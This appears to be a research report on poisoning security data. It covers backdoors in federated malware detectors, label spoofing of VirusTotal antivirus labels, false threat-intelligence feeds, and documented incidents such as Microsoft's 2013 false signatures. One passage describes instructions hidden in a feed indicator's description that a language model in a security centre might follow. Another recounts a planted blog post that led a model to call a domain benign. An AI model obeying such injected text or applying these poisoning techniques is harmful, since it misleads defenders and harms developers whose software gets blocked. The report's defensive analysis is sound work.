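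Lycklama and colleagues tested whether limiting updates to 1.5 times the median length stops backdoors. The limit stopped an attacker who had only one round, whatever the target. They also tested one attacker in every round, among 30 participants for handwritten digits and 40 for photographs. Backdoors targeting common inputs, such as ordinary sevens or green cars, succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The success rate for those targeting rare inputs, European-style sevens or one airline's planes, reached 50 per cent after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 rounds for the photographs.

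As with MIGO's airline backdoor, honest participants had too few examples of the rare inputs to correct the model. Training normally on mislabelled examples also planted these backdoors, so the attacker did not have to manipulate its update. Adding an artificial trigger to common inputs makes them rare, and this raised the attack's success rate by more than 85 percentage points for the digits and 25 for the photographs.

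A tighter limit would not solve this, because the model also needs small updates to learn about rare but genuine inputs, including new attacks. In the oilfield study, checking the direction of updates as well as their size did not stop the backdoors either.

Lycklama and colleagues still recommend size limits for large federations, where an attacker would need to control more than 1 per cent of the devices to take part often enough for the attack to work. A federation of ten companies lacks that protection because each company is 10 per cent of the participants. In the attack on DÏoT, the honest gateways could also have proved that their poisoned updates were within the size limit, and trusted hardware could have certified that they had followed the training procedure exactly.

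## How can shared malware labels be poisoned?

An attacker can poison shared malware labels by submitting harmless files that antivirus engines will flag. Classifiers trained on the resulting labels then learn from mislabeled files. No participant has to be hostile, and the attacker needs no access to anyone's training system.

### How a file gets its label

When someone submits a file to VirusTotal, the service checks the file's fingerprint for an existing result. If there is none, it forwards the file to about 70 antivirus engines, as *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) describes. The outcome is the number of engines that detect malware, such as 34 of 72. Researchers usually turn this count into a label with a threshold of $t$ detections.

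Studies disagree about how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. Of the 115 papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 required only one engine, nine set the threshold between two and four, and 15 set it at five or more. *MH-1M* (2025), which presents a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends four. *EMBERSim* (2023) reports that every malicious file in EMBER, an older Windows dataset, had more than 40 detections.

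The choice can decide the label. Here are three files that 70 engines have scanned:

| Engines that flag the file | $t = 1$ | $t = 4$ | $t = 41$ |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2 | Malicious | Benign | Benign |
| 13 | Malicious | Malicious | Benign |
| 45 | Malicious | Malicious | Malicious |

The count alone does not show whether the first file is a harmless program that two engines have misjudged or new malware that only two engines recognise. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that thresholds of one or two can produce false alarms, especially for new apps, and that thresholds between three and six worked best on its data. However, *Maat* (2020) found that the accuracy of any fixed threshold could change within four months.

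Naming the malware family takes another step because each vendor uses its own names. Tools such as AVClass extract the family name from each verdict, merge the aliases and count votes. *ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented report from nine engines. Two verdicts contain the name Andromeda, one Androm, two Gamarue and one Wauchos, all names for the same family. Two more contain no family name, and the last incorrectly gives Zbot. A tool that ignored aliases would find a tie between Andromeda and Gamarue, with two votes each. Merging the aliases gives Andromeda six votes to Zbot's one.

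Malware families are harder to identify from real antivirus reports. On 3,095 malicious Windows files whose families were known from published investigations, AVClass named the right family 54 per cent of the time at best, and the researchers' own tool, ClarAVy, did so 64 per cent of the time. For 19 per cent of the files, no antivirus engine had given the right name, so no method of counting the engines' votes could have found it.

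### Why the verdicts are not independent votes

Four detections may reflect only one independent judgement, because some vendors license their engine to others, some belong to the same company, and some copy other products' results. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 Windows files every day for more than a year, starting in August 2018. In one group of six engines, pairs had nearly identical histories of verdicts on an average of 98 per cent of the files. A single signature shared by that group could produce six detections, enough to pass a threshold of four.

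The engines also changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times, and more than half of these changes were part of brief reversals that typically lasted a day. Two-thirds of the changes coincided with an update to the engine. Some engines tended to follow others, though they may have been reacting to the same outside blacklist. When one engine's detection was enough to label a file malicious, 42 per cent of the files were labelled both malicious and benign at some point during the year, compared with 3 per cent when two detections were required. Yet 104 of the 115 surveyed papers had relied on a single scan.

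Later measurements suggest that a fixed list of related engines would soon be out of date. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) found that relationships between engines are highly volatile and that simple links between them explain less of their agreement than researchers had thought.

Antivirus engines share mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,172 Android malware samples whose families experts had identified in published reports. AVClass2 (the successor to AVClass) and ClarAVy gave the same wrong family for 25 per cent of the samples for which both named one. Classifiers identified about 97 per cent of families correctly when trained on the experts' labels, but only about 60 per cent when trained on ClarAVy's. Part of this gap comes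 from naming, since the classifiers trained on ClarAVy's labels still grouped most related samples together.

The pattern of the errors mattered as well as their number. One test used samples that Kaspersky's engine had assigned to a family, and by the experts' standard about 55 per cent of those assignments were wrong. When the researchers replaced the same share of correct labels with random wrong ones, one classifier reached 81 per cent accuracy, but it reached only 54 per cent when the wrong labels followed Kaspersky's typical confusions. An attacker should therefore do more damage with consistent errors than with the same number of random ones.

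### Getting engines to flag a harmless app

*Trust under siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could produce such errors through what it calls label spoofing. The attacker takes a harmless Android app, adds a small file that many engines already recognise as malicious, and submits the modified app. The engines correctly detect the file, but the app is still harmless because the file does nothing when the app runs.

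The classifiers in the study learn this false lesson because they ignore the part of the app that holds the added file, whereas the engines search the whole app for known signatures. The classifiers therefore train on what is effectively a harmless app labelled "malicious". The effect is the same as label flipping, although the attacker never edits a label.

Lan and colleagues added a file to each of 160 apps and submitted the apps to VirusTotal, where engines flagged all of them. On average, 13 of the 62 engines then available flagged each app. AVClass consistently assigned the apps to the same family as the added file, so an attacker can choose the family too. To check that repackaging alone had not caused the detections, they also submitted 20,284 repackaged apps without the added file, and no engine flagged any of them. They marked the 160 apps as research samples and later had VirusTotal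 delete them.

To avoid polluting VirusTotal further, the paper's larger test was run offline with 14 Android antivirus products, nine of which worked without an internet connection. At least one product flagged each of the 19,067 altered apps that were successfully installed. The paper gives an average detection rate of 2 per cent, which cannot be right if at least one of nine products flagged each app, so it probably means an average of two products.

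The spoofed apps averaged 13 detections, well above the threshold of four that *MH-1M* recommends but far below EMBER's 40. A threshold as high as EMBER's would have kept most of these apps out of the malicious class, but it would also have excluded real malware. In Bai and colleagues' collection, for example, the RelayNFC family averaged 13.2 detections.

### What the false labels did to classifiers

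The researchers simulated the effect on training by relabelling harmless apps as malicious in a dataset of about 41,000 apps, half of which were malware. They trained on four-fifths of the dataset and repeated each test with ten random splits. The percentages in the table are shares of the whole training set, so at 20 per cent, about two in five harmless apps had a false label. They set each classifier to flag one harmless app in 1,000, and the figures are the share of malware it caught.

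| Classifier and what it examines | No poison | 1% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear model, permissions and calls | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
| Boosted decision trees, permissions and calls | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| Neural network, permissions and calls | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Random forest, sequences of calls | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| Random forest, network of calls | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

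False "malicious" labels led to missed malware because of the limit on false alarms. A poisoned classifier gives harmless apps higher scores, so the operator has to raise the alarm threshold to stay within that limit, and more malware then scores below the threshold.

Lan and colleagues say that poisoning 1 per cent of samples is enough to disable a classifier, but this overstates most of their results. The largest drop at that level is 11.6 points, for the neural network, which is smaller than the 13.5-point standard deviation between its runs. If the operator accepts one false alarm in 100 harmless apps, the same network falls only from 90.3 to 88.3 per cent. Heavy poisoning is more clearly damaging, but poisoning 10 per cent of this training set means poisoning 3,287 apps.

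An attack on a single app needs far fewer poisoned samples. The researchers added slightly different copies of TikTok to the training set, all labelled as malware. When the operator accepted one false alarm in 100, five copies (0.015 per cent of the training set) were enough to make four of the five classifiers flag the real TikTok in every run. The fifth, a neural network, flagged it in 80 per cent of runs. Detection of real malware barely changed.

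The stricter limit of one false alarm in 1,000 gave some protection. Under it, the linear model never flagged TikTok, even with 1,000 copies, and the boosted trees needed 100 copies to flag it in 80 per cent of runs. The two random forests still flagged it in at least 80 per cent of runs with only five copies. For this test, the researchers altered the copies as rows of features rather than building working apps. They also targeted only one app, and five copies might not be enough in a training set of many millions.

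Federated training would not correct these errors if the participants all took their labels from the same service, because their honest updates would agree.

### Why it is easier to flag harmless software than to clear malware

With 70 engines and a threshold of four detections, an attacker needs four engines to flag a harmless file for it to be labelled malicious, but at least 67 to miss a malware file for it to be labelled benign. Shared technology makes the first task easier, because one signature may trigger several engines. With a threshold of 41, the first task becomes the harder one, since it requires 41 detections and the second requires only 30 misses.

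An attacker can get a harmless file flagged by adding something that engines already detect, but to get malware cleared, they must hide everything that any of those engines might detect and keep it hidden as the engines improve. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found that 29.6 per cent of files scanned more than once gained at least five detections between their first and last scans, while only 0.25 per cent lost at least five. A false "benign" label is therefore likely to be corrected sooner than a false "malicious" one. However, most of the flagged files were presumably real malware, so these figures do not show how long engines would keep flagging a spoofed app.

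Malware sometimes escapes every engine, as some samples of Gigabud, another family in Bai and colleagues' collection, did. But a clean scan may not be enough to get malware into a training set as a benign sample. The harmless apps in Lan and colleagues' dataset came from the Google Play store, so malware would also have had to pass the store's checks. An attacker who wants a classifier to miss malware may do better to plant a backdoor using harmless files that are correctly labelled.

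The easier attack, causing a false alarm, generally does less direct harm to users than causing a missed detection, because it blocks a safe app rather than letting malware run. It can still seriously harm the app's developer, since customers may stay away until someone investigates and corrects the verdict.

### Weighting engines and waiting

Weighting the engines can make the labels more reliable. ClarAVy counts related engines as one vote when they give the same name, and estimates how often each engine confuses one family with another. On the 3,095 Windows files, this weighting raised its accuracy to 64 per cent, from 60 per cent with a simple vote. Merging related votes would also make it harder to reach a detection threshold with one shared signature, but it would not stop label spoofing when unrelated engines all recognise the added file.

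Relying on a few reputable engines is no safer. When Zhu and colleagues disguised the code of two harmless programs with tools that legitimate developers also use, about three-quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the resulting files. Several reputable engines were among those that flagged the most files.

Waiting for verdicts to settle mainly helps with malware that engines miss at first. *EMBER2024* (2025), a malware dataset, takes its labels at least 90 days after a file's first submission and requires a new scan of every apparently benign file after at least 30 days. Someone has to request these scans, because VirusTotal did not repeat them automatically when *Maat* examined it. *LAMDA* (2025), which tracks Android labels over several years, also warns that old labels go stale.

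The delay may not correct a spoofed app's label, since the signature that triggered the engines is still there. Some labelling rules would not even trigger a new scan. The 2015 study labelled a file malicious at four or more detections and requested a new scan only if it had fewer than ten, so a typical spoofed app, with 13, would have kept its false label.

### Checking the files themselves

Lan and colleagues tested a filter that removes a training file if its label disagrees with the labels of the files most similar to it. The filter failed against 100 copies of TikTok. With the false-alarm rate capped at 1 per cent, every classifier still flagged the real app in at least 90 per cent of runs. The copies were one another's closest neighbours, so their false labels agreed. The filter might work better against five copies, because most of a copy's 11 nearest neighbours would then be other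 files, but Lan and colleagues did not test this.

The filter also removed useful data. Even with no poison in the training set, it reduced the share of malware that the random forest using call sequences caught from 59 to 12 per cent at the stricter limit on false alarms. Lan and colleagues suggest looking instead for files with nearly identical features but conflicting labels. They also suggest that classifiers use the parts of an app they now ignore, so they could learn that the added file, rather than the rest of the app, explains the label.

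Running a suspicious file in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, provides evidence that does not depend on signatures. A spoofed app would do nothing harmful there, but malware may also behave harmlessly if it detects the sandbox or is waiting for a command.

*MARS* (2026) provides limited evidence of how much behavioural data helps. It used a language model to judge 20 selected programs, 14 of them malicious, first from their code and then with a record of what they did when run. In one configuration, adding the record raised the number of malicious Windows programs that triggered an alert from five of seven to all seven, while the three harmless ones still triggered none. On Linux, the number of malicious programs detected in the same configuration fell from six of seven to five. The median analysis took between 174 and 233 seconds. At 200 seconds per file, analysing the 400,000 files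 a day that Joyce and colleagues planned to label with ClarAVy would require about 930 analyses running at once, around the clock.

### Tracing where a label came from

A trainer could use records of who submitted each file to spot a group of near-identical apps from one account, or to limit how many examples any one submitter contributes to a training set. An attacker could respond by spreading the files over many accounts (a Sybil attack). Digital signatures are harder to get around, because altering an app invalidates its developer's signature. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies use the original signatures to build lists of trusted apps. A trainer could also set aside copies that lack the developer's signature, but might then discard real malware hidden in copied apps.

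Bai and colleagues applied the strictest traceability rule, accepting a family label only if a published report named the family and identified the exact file. A spoofed app would have to fool the analyst who wrote the report, which is much harder than triggering a signature. But the reports yielded only 8,172 samples from nearly ten years, compared with the 1.34 million apps in *MH-1M*. Only 11 per cent of the samples appeared in a public report within 30 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28 per cent took more than a year. Such labels can provide a clean test set for a classifier, but they are too few and arrive too late to train one against new malware.

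## How can threat-intelligence feeds be poisoned?

An attacker can poison a threat feed by getting a harmless address or domain listed, by getting a malicious one cleared or buried in noise, or by planting false written reports. Defences against harmless entries being listed are the most developed, and include requiring agreement among many unconnected reporters and keeping lists of addresses never to block. False written reports are harder to stop, especially when a language model reads them.

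### What feeds contain and who acts on them

Security teams call the addresses, domains and file fingerprints in a feed "indicators". In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Vector Guo Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) collected 47 address feeds and eight file feeds over nearly eight months. The address feeds ranged from 185 to more than 540,000 entries. Some operators gather their own data with honeypots. Others pass on reports from users, and this can hide where an entry came from.

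Subscribers receive too many indicators to check each one by hand. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, says his company alone sends several thousand a week to fellow members of an industry alliance. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, interviewed 14 professionals whose organisations buy commercial feeds. The interviewees often loaded indicators into a SIEM, a system that collects an organisation's logs and raises alerts, and three treated free and paid sources alike when detecting attacks. Automation platforms can also look up an address during an investigation. Cortex XSOAR's *CrowdSec* documentation describes an integration that does this and has a setting for the source's reliability.

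Language models add another risk. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) considers security centres where the monitoring system looks up an address in outside feeds and passes the result to a language model. An attacker could submit an indicator whose description contains instructions to the model. The model might follow them, whereas a firewall that reads only the address would be unaffected.

### Getting a harmless address listed

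Feeds already list harmless addresses by mistake. Li and colleagues compiled 42,436 addresses belonging to consistently popular websites, and 21 of the 47 feeds listed at least one of them. These included addresses for GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. One paid malware feed also listed 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks (CDNs), which serve many unrelated websites from the same machines. A firewall that blocks a CDN address can cut staff off from many harmless sites.

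An attacker could cause such entries deliberately by sending false reports to a feed that accepts them, or by forging the source address on its own traffic so that honest sensors report the victim. Spoofed scans drew complaints against Tor relays in this way. Some feed operators would probably not notice. Six of the nine feeds of password-guessing attacks listed addresses that were unreachable on the internet at the time, even though a machine at such an address could not have completed a login attempt.

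The attacker may not need a false report. If the attacker hosts malware behind a CDN, an accurate report of the address can lead subscribers to block every site that shares that address.

### Getting a malicious address cleared or buried

Most feeds list only malicious things, so an attacker who wants a domain cleared has to persuade whoever interprets the evidence. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AuthRank* on a language model that answered questions from about 300 excerpts of threat reports, news and reference articles. They added a fictional blog post declaring a domain harmless, as an attacker might do before using the domain. The post advised readers to suppress alerts and mentioned that no engine on VirusTotal had flagged the domain, which is also what one would expect of a malicious domain that has not yet been used in an attack. No other document discussed the domain,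 so the model called it benign based on that post alone.

An attacker can bury a real warning by flooding analysts with alerts. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) used a language model to produce 110,740 paraphrases of real security posts. A classifier built to find security posts accepted 88 per cent of the paraphrases, which would have sent nearly 98,000 to the analysts' dashboard. Fact-checking each post might not help much, because they were based on real threats. Grouping similar posts would probably work better.

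### Why agreement between feeds is weak evidence

A subscriber often cannot confirm an address in a second feed before blocking it, because most feeds overlap very little. Li and colleagues found that more than 97 per cent of the addresses in feeds about botnets, malware, exploits and spam appeared in only one feed of their category. The figure was 88 per cent for password guessing and 73 per cent for scanning. A subscriber who required two listings would discard most of the addresses, including most of those used by real attackers.

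Expensive feeds have the same problem. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading vendors and found that 13.0 per cent of one vendor's indicators appeared in the other's feed, and 1.3 per cent in the reverse direction. Even for 22 attack groups that both vendors tracked, the average overlap was only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, the later listing came on average more than a month after the earlier one.

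An address's absence from a feed therefore says little about whether it is safe. Suppose a feed lists 2 per cent of malicious addresses and 0.01 per cent of harmless ones. The evidence from a listing and from an absence is:

$$\frac{P(\text{listed} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{listed} \mid \text{harmless})} = \frac{0.02}{0.0001} = 200 \qquad \frac{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{harmless})} = \frac{0.98}{0.9999} \approx 0.98$$

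Being listed multiplies the odds that the address is malicious by 200, while not being listed lowers them by only 2 per cent. The example's 2 per cent coverage is realistic for scanning. All the scanning feeds that Li and colleagues studied together listed less than 2 per cent of the scanners that a large block of monitored, mostly unused addresses recorded.

A second listing would multiply the odds by another 200 if the feeds were independent, but would not change them if one had copied the other. Among the free feeds that Bouwman and colleagues examined, 83 per cent of one feed's addresses also appeared in another. They had chosen feeds that others often reuse, so this overlap is not typical. Li and colleagues found that 93 per cent of one small feed appeared in a larger one, which had listed most of the shared addresses first. The small feed may have copied them, or both feeds may have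 recorded the same attackers. Other reuse is open. CESNET's *Feed* page, for example, shows that its reputation database includes CrowdSec's blocklist.

A contributor to a shared feed can mistake its own report for independent confirmation. Ankit Kumar Honey, who leads the team behind GitHub's Dependabot, explains in Help Net Security's *Your threat feed is someone else's database* (2026) that a community database combines reports from many contributors and loses track of who found what first, so an organisation's finding can return looking like someone else's. Honey recommends fingerprinting every contribution and discarding incoming records that match. This removes copies of the organisation's own reports, but not a false report that an attacker has sent to several feeds.

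### Can readers recognise a false report?

The best-known test on experts, reported in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), used GPT-2, a language model that is now very old. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained it further on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 real texts and 28 generated ones without looking anything up. They accepted 220 of the 280 generated texts as true (79 per cent) and 206 of the 280 real ones (74 per cent).

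The experts were right 47.5 per cent of the time by these counts, although the paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8 per cent. Neither figure is better than guessing. The experts might have done better if they could have checked the claims. The study is small, but *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) relies on it for evidence of human deception.

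Ranade and colleagues also fed a false text into a program that builds a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts. The graph linked the SolarWinds hack to made-up methods from the text, and queries returned those methods. This showed how an error spreads but did not measure how often that would happen.

Shafee and colleagues tested a larger set of short texts, which ChatGPT-4o had written to sound like security warnings without describing any real threat. Three professionals judged whether the texts resembled security content and rejected only 1,340 of 11,074, though they did not necessarily believe the other 88 per cent. After the researchers refined the prompt, the specialised classifier accepted 97 per cent of the texts, ChatGPT-4o 75 per cent and ChatGPT-5-mini 68 per cent.

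The researchers then retrained the specialised classifier in seven rounds on 9,402 of these texts, wrongly labelled as security-related. This simulated a system that learns from alerts its analysts have confirmed.

| False texts added so far | F1 score | Share of real security texts found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 0.93 | 93% |
| 4,500 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 6,000 | 0.86 | 85% |
| 7,242 | 0.78 | 77% |
| 9,402 | 0.57 | 49% |

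The classifier withstood the first few thousand false texts fairly well. By the end, nearly half of its training examples of security texts were false, far more than most analysts would probably confirm.

Security teams increasingly use language models to list the attack techniques described in a report. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) tests this task on reports altered by adding contradictory claims, mixing in passages about other incidents, or rewording the evidence for a technique. In its proposed system, several models read the whole report. The system accepts any technique that all of them find and has them argue for and against the rest using evidence from the text. On altered reports, its precision (the share of listed techniques that are correct) fell about half as much as that of leading models. The system does not check whether the report itself is true, so a consistent fabrication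 could still pass.

Jia and colleagues' defence, *AuthRank*, assesses the source instead. A language model checks whether each document continues the discussion in an earlier one, and *AuthRank* treats such links as citations. A document scores highly if well-cited documents cite it or if its authors have written others that scored well. In testing, the fictional blog post scored 0.05 out of 1, and the model answered that it did not know whether the domain was dangerous. In five further tests, each with ten false excerpts about a known attack group, the model gave four correct answers and declined to answer once.

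These tests are too small to give a reliable success rate, and the attacker did not try to manipulate the scores. *AuthRank* also gives a low score to a genuine first report by an unknown author, for the same reason that it scores the false post low. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often it would suppress such reports. Robust aggregation has the same problem with a site that is the first to see an attack.

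### How CrowdSec decides what to block

CrowdSec is a company that builds a blocklist from its users' reports. CrowdSec counted more than 300,000 active installations of its detection program in November 2026, which together sent over 60 million reports a day. By the company's own account, a report passes through these steps:

1. The program matches a server's logs against a rule, such as one for repeated failed logins. It sends CrowdSec the suspicious address, the time and the name of the rule.
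2. CrowdSec ignores the report if the user wrote or modified the rule. According to CrowdSec's *Community Blocklist* documentation, it checks this by comparing the rule's fingerprint with the published one.
3. It weights the report by its confidence in the rule, keeping 0, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the reports. Sixty reports under a rule at the 25 per cent level count as 15. It also considers how easily an attacker could forge the source address.
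4. It weights the report by the user's trust score.
5. It requires reports from at least 50 installations, and many more for some rules, spread across many different networks. Each must have reported accurately for at least six months.
6. It removes addresses that are known to be safe, such as those of CDNs, and applies further rules before adding the rest to the blocklist.

A user's trust score rises with months of regular reporting. It also rises when one of CrowdSec's honeypots records the same attack from an address the user has already reported, so a user cannot earn this credit by copying attacks that the honeypots have already found. The score falls if other users report the user's own address as an attacker. CrowdSec also says that a false report causes a severe and immediate loss of trust, and that it keeps a "canary" list of trustworthy addresses that cannot be blocked by reports,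 including Google's web crawler and Microsoft's update servers.

When CrowdSec introduced the trust scores, it explained that it had originally distributed only addresses that its honeypots had seen. It now reduces more than 22 million addresses reported over three months to a blocklist of 50,000 to 350,000, depending on the customer. It claims its curated lists have "zero false positives", but cites no independent test.

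The scheme should make a Sybil attack difficult. An attacker would need at least 50 machines on different networks and would have to help CrowdSec catch other attackers for six months. A patient attacker with a botnet might manage it, since 50 machines would be only one in 6,000 of all installations. The fingerprint check would not stop the attack, because someone who controls a server can write false log entries that match an official rule. Forged traffic could also make 50 honest installations report the same harmless address, so the score for forgeable addresses and the list of safe addresses are important even if every reporter is honest.

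CrowdSec also filters out attackers that hit only one or two machines, because it considers them irrelevant to other users. This removes a lot of noise, but a careful attacker who targets a few organisations would stay off the list too.

### Allow-lists, expiry dates and undoing mistakes

Subscribers can apply some of these checks themselves. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing indicators, warns analysts when an indicator matches its lists of well-known addresses and domains, such as those of public name servers and popular websites. These lists would catch many of the errors that Li and colleagues found, but they don't protect a small company whose address isn't on them. An indicator that matches a list should not be dismissed automatically, since attackers also use CDNs and other popular services.

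Expiry dates limit how long a false entry can do harm. Of the feeds Li and colleagues studied, one kept each address for 90 days and another for 30. Some feeds leave the expiry date to the subscriber. A shorter period removes mistakes sooner, but it also lets an attacker reuse an address sooner. Some feeds extend the period whenever they see the address again, so an attacker could keep a false entry listed by repeating the report. CrowdSec removes addresses automatically once reports stop. File fingerprints don't need to expire in the same way, because a file's contents never change, but a false one can stay listed until someone corrects it.

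GitHub's experience shows why subscribers also need a way to undo entries. Its Dependabot tool monitors more than 30 million software projects for dangerous components, and in 2026 it began taking malware advisories from a community database to cover eight software ecosystems. A false advisory can create a lot of work, because developers who receive one have to remove the package and replace every password or key it could have reached. Honey therefore recommends recording which upstream change produced each advisory, so that GitHub can withdraw everything from a bad change within minutes. His examples are honest mistakes, such as a report filed under the wrong package name. The same records would help after deliberate poisoning, but only once someone had noticed it.

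## Has poisoning been observed outside the laboratory?

Attackers have fed false information to shared security systems in everyday use, and in 2013 this caused false alarms for hundreds of thousands of Microsoft customers. But none of the best-known cases proves lasting damage to a trained detector. As of July 2026, *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, had no entry for an attack on a federated detector.

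Three things need evidence before an incident counts as a full case of poisoning. Someone must have contributed false data (the act), they must have meant to corrupt the detector (the intent), and a model that learned from the data must have become worse (the effect). The main cases meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Case | Act | Intent | Effect on a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored files sent to antivirus companies, 2012–13 | Well documented for 2013 | Deliberate, but the motive is unknown | None shown; the files caused false signatures |
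| Ransomware variants on VirusTotal, 2020 | One company's report | Unknown | MITRE asserts one without measurements |
| False reports to Gmail, 2017–18 | Google's own account | Clear, on that account | None reported |
| Forged scans in the name of Tor relays, 2024 | Well documented | Probably to get the relays blocked | No learned model involved |

### Two tests with harmless files

The antivirus affair began with a test by Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company that suspected rivals of copying its verdicts without examining the files. In a statement, Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that in 2010 it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal, only once, and later gave them to journalists. The files were useless programs, so a wrong verdict on them would not have disrupted anyone's computer.

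KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, quotes a Reuters report about ten files made by a German computer magazine. VirusTotal was told that Kaspersky considered the files malicious, and within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared all ten dangerous.

A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015) quotes a 2012 forum post attributed to Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder. According to the post, Kaspersky's product flagged half of about 20 dummy programs. Other products then flagged the same half, even using Kaspersky's names for them, and ignored the rest. If the post is genuine, the unflagged half served as a control group, and the result would show that the other companies were following Kaspersky's verdicts rather than reacting to something odd in the files.

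Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, ran a similar test by 2012. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web itself never had.

These were demonstrations, but they ran on live services and changed what real products detected. They also showed observers how a false verdict could spread.

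### The doctored files of 2012 and 2013

Kaspersky Lab says that in 2012 it was one of several companies that issued false alarms after an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. It gives no numbers. Microsoft described in much more detail what happened to its own products the following year.

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to treat three legitimate programs as malware: a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that the mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Microsoft then found that its automated systems had received hundreds of doctored files the day before. Someone had taken clean programs and inserted fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors use to recognise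 malware.

In slides for the same conference, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Batchelder and Jia (2013) explained that Microsoft's automation had misclassified the doctored programs as disguised malware. It produced a signature from their clean code, so the signature also matched unaltered software on customers' computers. One of Microsoft's partners copied a signature and raised a false alarm too.

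The sender submitted about 300 such files to VirusTotal between 6 March and 12 April, using the Tor anonymity network. About 2,000 junk files followed from 29 April. These appeared designed to match the signatures of unrelated programs, and they almost caused another false alarm. Many vendors passed the files on to each other and wrote detections for them. Two of the files reached the collection that AV-Test, an independent laboratory, used to test antivirus products that August. A product that correctly ignored those two would presumably have lost marks.

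The attacker clearly built the files to trigger detections, but may not have been aiming at printers. Batchelder and Jia assumed the attacker was looking for weaknesses in the automation, and described a targeted attack on a chosen program as something still to come. They also searched the previous three months for signs that someone had already used Microsoft's products as a weapon. They found six suspicious events but could not reach a conclusion about any of them.

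The incident is not known to have harmed any trained model. The damage came from software that writes signatures automatically, the same kind of software that researchers poisoned in 2006 when they attacked a worm-signature generator. The incident is still the closest real precedent for the label spoofing that Lan and colleagues demonstrated in 2026, since both rely on adding something recognisable to a harmless program. A classifier trained on the vendors' verdicts from that spring would have received false labels, although nobody appears to have measured the effect.

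Microsoft changed its systems to recognise doctored clean files and to write only narrow signatures for them. It also stopped giving a file more weight because other vendors detected it, and proposed that companies state where they got the files they share. Despite these changes, Microsoft reports another doctored file in December 2013, in a text reposted by the blog Secure Hunter (2014). Microsoft's measure of the impact of incorrect detections rose that month to one in 100,000, about ten times the usual level.

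### The accusation against Kaspersky

*Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015), published by Reuters in August 2015, reports accusations by two former Kaspersky employees. They said the company had spent years tricking competitors' products into flagging harmless files, with Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies that he thought were copying his software. According to their account, engineers added bad code to a common program and sent the altered version anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would then flag the original as well.

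Kaspersky Lab denied all the allegations. It said it had never run such a secret campaign, which it called "unethical, dishonest and illegal", and that it had been a victim in 2012. It added that antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents and their possible motives, and that the source was still unknown. Eugene Kaspersky also responded on his blog. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab accused of creating fake malware to discredit competitors* quotes him as saying that Reuters had published the story "without a shred of evidence".

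The accusation remains unproven. Both sources were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail, so nothing they said ties the company to the files of March 2013. Their description of the method matches what Microsoft found, but Microsoft had presented its findings publicly almost two years before the accusation, so they could have known the method without seeing it used at Kaspersky. The 2010 test shows that the company understood the weakness and resented the copying, but others in the industry also understood the weakness by the time of the 2013 attacks.

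Sharov doubted the story, although he had little commercial reason to defend a rival. He questioned its timing, because relations between Russia and the United States were worsening, and argued that such an attack could not work against a company that analysed every file itself. The second argument is weak if he meant that only companies without their own analysis were at risk, because Microsoft had a large analysis system and the doctored files fooled it.

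### Ransomware variants on VirusTotal

The ATLAS entry "VirusTotal Poisoning" describes the catalogue's only incident in which someone allegedly poisoned a security product's training data. Researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples shared 74 to 98 per cent of their code and had the same compile time, which suggests that they came from a single original. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code.

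Many of the variants did not work. The entry says in one place that they would not always run and in another that most would not. Even so, several vendors began to classify them as the ransomware family. MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned the data used to train models to recognise that family.

The entry does not support this conclusion with a measurement, such as a change in detection. It also names no vendor or model and lists no references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a second database, repeats the description, so the two entries amount to one report.

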